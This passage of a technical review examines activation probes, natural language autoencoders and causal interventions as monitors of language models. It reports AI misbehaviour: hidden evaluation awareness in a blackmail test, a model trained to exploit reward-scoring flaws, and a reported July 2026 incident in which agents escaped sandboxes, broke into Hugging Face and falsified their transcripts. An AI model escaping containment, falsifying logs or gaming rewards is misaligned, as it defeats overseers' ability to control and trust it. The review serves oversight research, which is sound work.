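The paraphrased control is the hardest to interpret. On the forum task, the original activations beat it by 0.07 to 0.10, but the paraphrase changed the wording as well as the activations. The label also differed after paraphrasing in about 17% of Qwen3-14B's test cases. A text-only reader of the original post would also have had the original wording, so this gap doesn't measure what activations add to the transcript.

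Monitors trained on the serialized and system-prompted controls, which keep the wording of the forum posts, did nearly as well as the original. Most of the monitor's accuracy therefore doesn't depend on a trace left only by the original run. Whether text alone is enough remains untested, because every control still gave the monitor the same model's activations, and the comparison included no separate model trained to predict the labels from the text. The 0.014 measures how much the original run adds over a rereading by the same model. Activations could add more than that over text alone.

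Original activations mattered more in the cases where paraphrasing changed the label. Both versions had followed the hint, so the model's answer without the hint must have depended on the phrasing. All the predictors did worse on these cases, with the margin's AUROC up to 0.275 lower than on the others. Monitors with original activations had the highest average for every model, often by a wider gap than usual. The paraphrased control is bound to do poorly on these cases because its input comes from a run in which the model behaved differently.

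In another test on Qwen3-14B, the monitor saw only the neutral conversation and had to predict whether a given hint would change the answer. Original activations still helped, so the benefit does not depend on seeing the model's response to the hint. Oldfield and colleagues do not claim to know where the benefit comes from. They also note that the margin might be less useful for behaviour that unfolds over many steps, where there is no single pair of answers to compare.

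### Describing a prompt and predicting an act

A monitor meant to prevent harm must give a warning before the model acts. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi) tested whether three kinds of readings could give such a warning, and none became a robust monitor.

The researchers began with a direction in the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that perfectly separated a fine-tuned version of the model from the base version (AUROC 1.000). The direction distinguished which model was running but did not predict what the model was about to do. The reading never crossed its threshold in 143 contexts taken just before the model's turn, or in 342 cases where the researchers supplied the start of an unsafe reply and the model continued it.

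With Llama-3.1-8B, they used the activations at the last token of such a supplied opening to try to predict whether the model would carry on. Probes identified the prompt's subject area almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's next behaviour reached an AUROC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points above always guessing the more common outcome. Probes trained on one subject area and applied to another gave no improvement in five of the six pairings.

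An AUROC of 0.8 can come entirely from the subject area. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of prompts about weapons and about fraud, and the model continues 80% of the weapons replies and 20% of the fraud replies. A probe that detects only the subject has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, which gives:

AUROC = (0.8 + (1 − 0.2)) / 2 = 0.8

This probe would score 0.5 on the weapons prompts alone, because it gives all of them the same reading. To find out whether a probe predicts the act, an engineer has to match the test cases as closely as the training examples.

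Fomin and colleagues made this kind of comparison with Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. They measured how far its activations lay along directions associated with emotions. The readings made sense as descriptions of the scene. But in two versions of the scenario that began with identical text, the model's internal states were indistinguishable until the text diverged, because activations depend only on the tokens so far. The researchers also steered the model along the emotion directions, but steering it along unrelated directions, for cats, weather, sports and geography, weakened the case that the effects were specific to emotion.

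Random sampling also limits what activations can add. If a model commits blackmail in half of its runs from the same prompt, its activations at the end of the prompt are the same in every run, so at best they can show that the risk is 50%. That may be enough reason to watch the run more closely, but a text monitor that recognised the scenario might give the same warning.

### Translating activations into words

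The case for reading activations is stronger when a model represents something it doesn't write down. A probe can look only for states that an engineer has thought to label. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to turn activations into readable text in order to find states nobody had thought of. The work comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

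A natural language autoencoder works as follows:

1. Researchers run ordinary text through the model they want to study and save the residual stream at one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through.
2. A copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives a single activation h in place of a word in a fixed prompt. It writes a description z of up to a few hundred tokens.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an estimate of the original activation.
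4. Training adjusts both copies to make the estimate more accurate. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a closer reconstruction.

The training loss is the average squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction R(z):

L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the share of variance that the reconstruction explains, where h̄ is the average activation:

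FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions leave out a fair amount.

The loss does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score went up. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, and this step alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. They also penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. To check for a hidden code between the two copies, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

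Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions contained facts known from the context, such as a user's occupation. They acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of these tests. The results show that the descriptions improved with training, but not whether they add anything to the transcript.

### Unspoken test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

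Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing the model. A major concern in such audits is evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Test results would be misleading if the model behaved well only when it recognised a test. Auditors usually look for this awareness in what the model writes, so they miss any that it doesn't write down.

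One test checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer named Kyle after learning that he plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

To measure this across many transcripts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and had a language model judge whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automated judge on 97% of them.

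On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware of being tested, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and under 1% for real conversations on Claude's website.

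Counting any one of 50 descriptions makes the measure sensitive to rare errors. If the method wrongly mentioned a test in one description out of a thousand, it would flag about 5% of transcripts by chance:

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

The low rate on ordinary conversations suggests that errors are less common than that, at least in such conversations. For coding, Anthropic's internal coding sessions are the more relevant baseline. The method flagged 2 of 50, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few sessions, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so the 16% on the destructive-action test is less striking than the 26% on SWE-bench.

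No one can directly observe whether the model "believes" it is being tested, so the researchers varied conditions that should affect that belief and checked whether the measure changed. The measure was higher on evaluations than in real use. Steering the model towards a direction associated with being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering the other way lowered it. When they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

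These checks support the claim that the method detects something related to testing, but they are weaker evidence that it detects a belief. A realistic rewrite makes the prompt look less like a test, so the measure would also fall if the descriptions only reflected the prompt's format, as Devbunova found simpler probes did. Steering adds a testing-related vector to the activations the verbalizer reads, so a rise in the measure mainly confirms that the verbalizer can recognise such a vector.

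Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the measure as a way to compare conditions. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test. On the blackmail test, the measure was lower than the rate of awareness expressed in the written text, apparently because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand often miss the relevant passage.

Other findings from the audit were easier to corroborate. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched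 the training data. A search for mismatched languages might have found these examples without reading activations, but the descriptions gave the researchers a reason to look.

In another case, auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, supported this explanation. References to deception appeared in the descriptions only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

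They also edited descriptions to see whether the model's output would change. In a rhyming task, they replaced every reference to a rabbit with one to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's residual stream. The model then produced the new rhyme about half the time. In another task, the user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt, even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common, and the increase was larger than when they steered with a random vector.

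### When the description is wrong

The verbalizer's descriptions often contain false claims about the text. Its description of the rhyming couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt. Its description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Training made the descriptions more informative, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant.

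An auditor can check a claim about the text by reading the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did so systematically and found some patterns:

- Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations.
- Claims that recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim from a description usually made reconstruction worse than deleting a false one, but this was too noisy to settle any single case.

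It is unclear whether these patterns carry over to claims about what the model was "thinking", which are the claims auditors most want but have no text to check against. The verbalizer is a copy of a capable language model, so it could infer from an activation about blackmail and an engineer that the scene is probably a safety test, even if the original model had not drawn that conclusion. The researchers speculate that this is less likely than if they asked the model afterwards, because the verbalizer sees one activation and not the whole conversation. They read the descriptions for recurring themes and try to confirm those themes by other methods.

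They also tested whether the method helps with a complete investigation. An automated auditor had to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the scoring of AI answers, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in under 3% with other tools. This is better evidence than the awareness rates that the method adds something, because the auditor could question the model and read its replies with or without the autoencoder.

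The success rate is still low, and the autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the auditor found. When the auditor could search the pretraining data, which included documents describing the flaws, the search worked well on its own and the autoencoder gave no added benefit. The verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it may have used information stored in its own weights as well as the activations it was given.

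Because the autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript or to use for monitoring a training run at scale. It suits an investigator who already has a suspicious transcript and needs ideas about what caused it.

### Why laboratories want these readings

Text monitors depend on models continuing to write down the reasoning that matters. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting towards immediate safety work. One reason was that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The team now wants to improve and deploy monitors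 that inspect activations directly. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar shift at Google DeepMind, away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

AISI has found the same trend in its tests of models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. In its primer, AISI adds that the stakes rise with an agent's access, for instance when it works in critical infrastructure or on AI safety research, and warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. That warning applies equally to activation monitors, which do not become more accurate just because text monitoring gets weaker.

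A probe can also be useful when its reading adds no information, because it takes much less compute than a language model that reads everything. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

Investigators also want readings after an incident. Lindsey writes that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that the team has worked on several recent investigations, including of cyberattacks by Claude on real people and systems. The blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) discusses an investigation that had no such readings. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems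 of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to falsify those transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated. According to Henry, METR's 91-page report does not contain the word "activation".

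The case does not show that activations were necessary to detect the attack. OpenAI concluded in its report, which Henry quotes, that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. Activations might have helped more to explain why the agents acted as they did, although Henry notes Google DeepMind's warning that most existing techniques work poorly on large models and long agentic tasks.

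The investigators could not have recovered the activations later. OpenAI told METR that the main model was no longer available, even to OpenAI's own researchers. Even with the model, replaying a falsified transcript would have produced the activations for the falsified text. A developer that wants this evidence after an incident has to save the activations as the agent works, or keep both the model's weights and a token log that the agent cannot edit.

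## Testing whether the model uses the state a probe reads

A probe can provide information that the transcript lacks and still read something the model doesn't use. To check for this, an engineer can remove that information from the activations, swap activations between two runs, or add a vector to the activations. These interventions test different things, and each can give misleading results.

### A toy case

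Suppose a model's internal state h is a pair of numbers, always either (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and its output is three times the second number:

h = (h₁, h₂)

output = 3 · h₂

A probe that reads only h₁ distinguishes the two states perfectly, but only because h₁ always matches h₂. Changing h₁ by −2 in the state (1, 1) gives (−1, 1), which flips the probe's classification but leaves the output at 3.

A probe fitted to this data would probably weight both numbers equally, since nothing in the data favours either. Its unit direction is w = (1/√2, 1/√2). Pushing the state by −2 along that direction gives:

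(1, 1) − 2w ≈ (−0.41, −0.41)

output ≈ 3 × (−0.41) ≈ −1.24

The push changed the output's sign only because it moved h₂. It also moved h₁, which supplies half of the probe's reading but has no effect on anything. When steering along a probe's direction changes the output, that direction overlaps with something the model uses, but the overlap may be partial.

### Removing the information

Ablation means removing or neutralising part of a network's state. Concept erasure is a form of ablation that removes the directions from which a linear probe can predict a given label. It tests whether the model needs the information:

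1. Confirm that a probe can decode the label at the chosen layer.
2. Remove the probe's direction from each activation. If w is a unit vector along that direction and h̄ is the average activation, the new activation is h̃ = h − (w · (h − h̄)) w.
3. Run the remaining layers from h̃ and compare the output with that of a normal run.
4. Repeat with random directions in place of w.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced this approach for language models. If a model uses a word's part of speech to predict the next word, erasing the part of speech should make its predictions worse. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) breaks the argument into four checks. The information must be present, removing it must make the model perform worse, and the drop in performance must be larger than the drop from removing the same amount of random information. Putting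 the information back should then bring performance close to its original level.

Deleting anything from an activation can do some damage, so random removal serves as the control. The damage also depends on the erasure method. The original studies repeatedly fit a classifier and removed its direction until no linear classifier worked, which can delete many directions. The 2025 paper tests two more precise methods. Mean projection removes only the direction between the average activations of the classes. LEACE makes the smallest change that leaves linear classifiers no better than chance.

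Even a precise erasure can lead to a false conclusion. In the toy case, erasing the label along w turns both states into (0, 0), and the output becomes 0. The output depends on something the erasure removed, but it would be wrong to infer that it depends on h₁. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that amnesic probing assumes a procedure can remove the target property without removing others. When two properties always occur together in the data, that data can't be used to determine which one a procedure removes.

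A null result can also mislead. Setting h₁ to 0 leaves the output unchanged, which shows that the model does not use h₁, but the model could still use the copy of the label in h₂. A language model may likewise contain a second copy at another token or in a nonlinear form that linear erasure does not remove.

### Swapping activations between two runs

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to test whether it carries the difference between them:

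1. Choose a source input and a target input that differ in the property of interest and lead to different outputs.
2. Run the model on the source input and save its activations.
3. Run it on the target input, but replace the activation at one layer and token with the saved one.
4. Let the model finish and measure how far its output moves towards the source's output.

In the toy case, copying h₁ from (−1, −1) into (1, 1) leaves the output at 3, whereas copying h₂ changes it to −3. As a control, the engineer can patch from a source that has the same property as the target but differs in other ways. If the output changes, the patch is carrying something other than that property. The engineer can also check the result by patching a token that should be irrelevant.

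Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with probing in a vision transformer that counts objects in images. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. The model also has an extra token, CLS, that gathers information from the whole image and supplies the answer. They fine-tuned the 12-layer model on pictures of black squares and rectangles until it counted up to ten objects without error. Then they fitted probes for the total count and patched activations between pairs of images, such as an image of two objects and a copy with one object removed.

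The probes and the patches disagreed about where the count was:

| Token and layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object tokens, middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
| Object tokens, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token, middle layers | Yes, around 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The middle-layer result is more surprising. When Huang and Chang patched the token of an object that appeared in both images, the model's answer changed from 1 to 2, even though the number of visible objects in the target image stayed the same. The token evidently carried information about the rest of the image that later layers used, although a probe could not read an accurate count from it.

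The information carried by the patch was imprecise. When the source image had three objects and the target had only a rectangle, patching the rectangle's token raised the model's answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. A successful patch therefore does not always show that the model used the label the engineer had in mind. The patch moves everything that differs between the two activations, and the model may use a cruder signal.

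The final-layer object tokens show the opposite mismatch. By that layer the count had spread to all the tokens, so a probe could read it almost anywhere, but the model had apparently stopped passing it from the object tokens to CLS. At the very end of the network, the object tokens cannot affect the answer, because it comes from CLS.

Language models also have activations that cannot affect their response. The last layer's output at a token affects only the prediction of the next token, because later tokens cannot attend to it. If the next token is already part of the user's prompt, changing that output cannot affect the response. A probe there might accurately decode information about the prompt, but its accuracy could not show that the model was using that particular activation.

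### Adding a vector

Engineers add a vector to test whether a direction is enough to move the output:

1. Collect activations from two groups of examples, such as answers given with high and low confidence.
2. Subtract one group's average from the other's to get a vector v, or use the probe's weights.
3. On new inputs, replace h with h + α · v and vary the strength α, including its sign.
4. Repeat with vectors of the same length in random or unrelated directions.

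A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model and change its answer, so the comparison with other vectors is essential. This comparison works only if activations have many dimensions. In the two-number toy case, a push of length 2 at right angles to the equally weighted probe can also bring the output to −1.24, while the probe's reading stays the same. If the state had 5,000 numbers, a random direction would typically overlap with h₂ by only about 1/√5000 ≈ 0.014, and a push of the same length in that direction would move the output by less than 0.1.

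A direction can steer a model that does not normally rely on it, and the usual mistake is to infer such reliance from the steering. The added vector may create a state that rarely or never occurs by itself, or start a process that the model could carry out but was not carrying out.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found many cases that call for this caution. Nadaf studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples in the input. To make one for naming capital cities, Nadaf took the average activations on inputs with worked examples and subtracted the average on inputs without them. The study covered 12 tasks and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

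Nadaf used the logit lens to test whether the answer was decodable before steering. This method takes activations from earlier layers and applies the model's own final step, which turns an activation into scores for possible next tokens. Nadaf had expected to find answers that were decodable but that a function vector could not bring out. With accuracy above 10% counted as success, this happened in only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model, while steering worked without decoding in 10. For capital cities, a vector added at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B gave 88% accuracy, but the logit lens placed the right token among its top ten at most 5.6% of the time at any layer of the unsteered model.

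Some of this information was present in a form that the logit lens could not read. Correcting each layer's scale and offset closed 1 of the 14 gaps counted for that check. A small neural network trained as a probe then recovered the answer in 5 of the 10 cases. For the colours of objects, the probe had the right colour among its top ten guesses at least 82% of the time on every model, but a control probe trained on shuffled labels did at least as well because there are so few common colours. Without the control, Nadaf would have counted six false successes.

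The remaining five cases do not prove that the models use hidden answers that nobody can decode. The steering test accepted the right answer anywhere in the next few tokens, while the logit lens was checked only for the answer's first token at one position. For capital cities, the lens did best at Llama's last layer, where it gives the model's own next-token prediction. The unsteered model was apparently not about to write the capital next. The function vector got it to do so, and Nadaf argues that such vectors work more like an instruction than an answer. Even very effective vectors gave mostly meaningless tokens when projected onto the vocabulary.

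*Steerable but Not Decodable* found that steering with function vectors could change the final answer in Llama and Gemma with almost no effect on what the logit lens showed at intermediate layers. It concludes that tools that translate activations into vocabulary would miss this kind of intervention on those models. In Mistral's models, steering often made the answer readable in later layers.

### Confidence and the decision to abstain

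Some of the models that answered the Hungerford question declined to answer when the probe's score was low, but that correlation did not show whether low confidence caused the refusals. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested for such a causal link in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They also tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but excluded it from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

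The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, which the researchers converted to multiple choice with four options. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and its wrong options include Linus Pauling and the Golden Gate. The main experiments used 1,000 questions and had four phases:

1. The model had to choose one of the four options, and the researchers measured its confidence.
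2. It saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma's activations towards higher or lower confidence and measured how often it abstained.
4. They told each model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

They measured confidence in two ways. Calibrated confidence is the probability that the model gives its chosen option, after an adjustment to make probabilities match accuracy. If z holds the model's raw scores for the options, the adjusted probabilities are:

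C = softmax(z / τ)

The researchers chose τ using a separate set of 1,000 questions. Its value for GPT-4o was 4.1, so the unadjusted probabilities were far too extreme. To measure verbal confidence, they showed the model its own answer in a separate run and asked it to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

#### Predicting abstention

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. With the option to abstain, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. The researchers then used its confidence in phase 1 to predict whether it would abstain in phase 2:

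P(abstain) = σ(b₀ + b₁ · C + b₂ · D)

D measures how easy the question is by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly in 20 runs with the options in different orders. Using phase 1 confidence avoids circularity because the model had not yet seen the option to abstain. With confidence as the only predictor, b₁ was −4.87. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

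Kumaran and colleagues also tried predicting abstention from the question's subject, its style, and how easily a search could find relevant text. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these or of difficulty, but it was still far from a complete explanation, with a pseudo-R² of 0.106, where 1 is a perfect fit. They report that GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%, but their confidence-only regression puts that point at 2.746 / 4.871, or about 56%.

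Calibrated confidence and verbal confidence both predicted abstention in all four models, and each added predictive information beyond the other. This was true even though verbal confidence was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for calibrated confidence.

#### Steering Gemma

These correlations do not show that confidence causes abstention, so the researchers intervened on the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They used phase 2 activations from the last token of the prompt, and considered only questions that Gemma had answered correctly rather than declined. They ranked these questions by the margin between answering and abstaining:

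m = max(C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄) − C₅

Here C₁ to C₄ are the confidences in the real options and C₅ is the confidence in abstaining. They picked 25 questions from each end of the ranking, balancing each group across answer positions. The steering vector was the average activation of the high-margin group minus that of the low-margin group. They scaled it to 3% of the typical size of the residual stream, multiplied it by factors between −2 and 2, and added it at one layer at a time while Gemma answered 500 other questions.

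Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest steering towards low confidence raised the rate to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The effect was largest at layer 31, about halfway through the network.

Steering had much less effect on accuracy. Under the strongest low-confidence push, Gemma answered only a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. Under the strongest high-confidence push, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. Gemma's confidence separated right from wrong answers only weakly on this test, so making it more cautious mostly made it answer fewer questions, and an engineer would need more than this vector to correct its errors.

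#### The mediation analysis

Steering might change abstention by changing the model's confidence, or by changing how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence. Kumaran and colleagues then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through each path. They measured the confidence path by the change in m compared with the unsteered run. For the other path, which they call policy, they fitted curves relating confidence in the best real option to the chance of abstaining, with and without steering, and took the difference between the curves.

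The table gives the estimated effect of one unit of steering strength on the log-odds of abstaining.

| Path | Effect | Share of total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Through confidence | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Through policy | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct, through neither | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total | −0.82 | |

The paper gives the first two shares, and the third follows from its figures. The shares add up to more than 100% because effects on log-odds do not divide exactly in this kind of model, so the 67.1% is not a fraction of a fixed total. Adjusting for question difficulty raised the confidence share to about 71%.

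This analysis is weaker evidence than it looks, because we would expect a large effect through the change in m whether the vector encoded confidence or the decision. Gemma always picked its most probable option, and the calibration does not change the order of the options. Gemma therefore abstained exactly when C₅ was larger than its confidence in every real option, which is when m was negative. Any intervention that makes Gemma switch between answering and abstaining must do so by changing m.

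#### Changing the threshold

In phase 4, GPT-4o abstained more often as the researchers raised the threshold in its instructions, but it did not apply the thresholds exactly. When its confidence was 80%, the instructions called for it to answer until the threshold reached 80%, but it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of about 46%. Its phase 1 confidence and the stated threshold had effects of similar size on whether it abstained.

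The other models also responded to both, although Gemma needed a different prompt. With the original wording, it rarely abstained until the threshold was very high, so the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Phase 4 shows that instructions can change how a model converts confidence into a choice. But the researchers set only the threshold, and confidence varied naturally with the question, so this phase adds no direct evidence that the model causally uses the internal state.

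### Did the steering vector encode confidence or the decision?

The steering vector came from the margin between answering and abstaining, so it may partly encode the decision whether to answer. In the high-margin group, average confidence was 0.64 in the best option and 0.12 in abstaining. In the low-margin group, it was 0.29 and 0.27. Gemma had answered every question in both groups, but it had come close to abstaining in the low-margin group. Subtracting one group from the other might therefore produce a direction for "lean towards answering" rather than "this answer is probably right". Steering along either direction would change how often Gemma abstains.

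Some details favour the confidence interpretation. About 70% of the difference in margin between the groups came from confidence in the best option, and 30% from confidence in abstaining. The effect also peaked in the middle of the network, whereas a vector that simply made the abstention token more likely might be expected to work best near the end. But the function vectors suggest that a model can also make decisions in its middle layers, so the location is not conclusive.

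A better test would build the vector from phase 1 activations, recorded before the model was given any option to abstain, and apply it in phase 2. Kumaran and colleagues used phase 2 activations because steering vectors tend to work best in the context they came from. Using phase 1 activations seems feasible, since their linear probe at the token just before the phase 1 answer explained 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence and 39% in verbal confidence.

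The same phase 1 activations also contained information about later abstention that neither confidence measure captured. After the researchers accounted for both measures, the activations still predicted abstention with an AUROC of 0.77, and further controls for difficulty, question content and the full spread of probabilities lowered this only to 0.75. The researchers do not know whether the extra information is a richer form of confidence, a general reluctance to answer certain kinds of question, or something else. A probe for correctness added nothing to the prediction, so the extra information was not a better estimate of whether the answer was correct.

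The steering experiment compared steered runs with unsteered runs, not with runs steered by random vectors of the same length. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the results, because steering in opposite directions had opposite effects and the output stayed orderly. Random vectors would still have shown how much of the change was specific to this direction. The experiment is good evidence that, in Gemma, a state tied to the choice between answering and abstaining affects that choice. The state is plausibly confidence, given the phase 1 correlations in all four models, but the steering doesn't establish that.

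### Answers that form before the written reasoning

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning works best if that reasoning determines the answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether the answer was settled before the reasoning began. They asked five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models yes-or-no questions on four subjects (for example, whether a statement about sports is plausible) and read the activations at the last token before the reasoning.

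The probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly for questions about anachronisms and social behaviour, with AUROCs of 0.988 or higher. The AUROCs ranged from 0.808 to 0.961 for sports and from 0.688 to 0.878 for logical deduction. Written reasoning also tended to improve accuracy most on logical deduction, so the models probably worked out more of the answer to those questions as they wrote.

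Next, Cox and colleagues added or subtracted the probe's direction during the response. This always flipped more answers than using random directions of equal length at right angles to the probe's. The random directions also flipped answers, often at rates that levelled off near 50%, as would be expected if the model had become confused and was guessing. The difference was clearest in the larger models, which the random directions disrupted less.

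When steering led to a wrong answer, the models often wrote reasoning to support it. In one case, the model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. In others, it wrote true premises and then a conclusion that did not follow. This makes it less likely that steering merely made the models incoherent, although incoherent reasoning became more common with stronger steering.

But the researchers steered at every token after the prompt, including the final answer, so the vector could have affected that answer directly instead of changing a commitment the model had already made. Stopping the steering before the answer would help separate these explanations. Cox and colleagues also suspect that the direction represents a general concept such as "implausible" rather than the answer itself.

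A probe can predict a model's answer before the reasoning even when later text can still change that answer. Replacing the reasoning with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, but replacing it with reasoning that led to the wrong conclusion changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms in every model.

Cox and colleagues had little success steering the one reasoning model they tested. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success steering two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They studied the models' decisions about whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. Before the models had written any reasoning, probes predicted these decisions with an AUROC above 0.90 on both benchmarks.

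Such a probe might read only the situation, as Fomin and colleagues found for unsafe continuations. One of the benchmarks mixed requests that the available tools could handle with requests they could not. A probe that detected whether the tools could handle a request would predict most decisions without reading a decision.

The steering results go some way towards answering this objection. Esakkiraja and colleagues used the average difference between activations that preceded a tool call and those that did not. At the strongest setting, between 11% and 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model, benchmark and direction:

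| Model and benchmark | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

In a comparison test, steering at a similar strength with a direction for true and false statements from another dataset flipped no decisions. This is strong evidence that the effect was specific to the tool-call direction. It does not fully establish whether the vector made the model more inclined to use a tool or made the tool seem more suitable. Either change could explain what happened when a user asked Qwen3-4B to play a song and the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model explained that it could not play music, while the steered model set the volume to 100.

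Steering GLM-Z1-9B against what the probe read rarely changed its decisions on When2Call, even though the probe predicted them well. Tripling the steering strength raised the share of prevented calls only from 10% to 11%. As in the study by Cox and colleagues, the steering continued while the model wrote its response, so the flipped decisions do not show that the choice was final before the reasoning started.

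### Which results support which claim

None of these studies combined erasure, patching and steering on the same probed state. The table shows what an engineer can conclude from different combinations of results. "Beats its control" means that the intervention has a larger effect than a random or unrelated intervention of the same size.

| Results | Claim they support | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
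| A probe predicts the label on new inputs | The information is decodable | Whether the model uses it |
| The probe succeeds, but patching that activation changes nothing | The model does not rely on that copy, as with the final-layer object tokens of Huang and Chang | Whether it uses a copy elsewhere |
| Erasing the label changes the output and beats its control | The model needs something that the erasure removed | Whether it needs the label or a property that occurs with it |
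| Patching changes the output, but a probe reads the label poorly | The activation carries something the model uses, as in the middle layers of the counting model | What that is |
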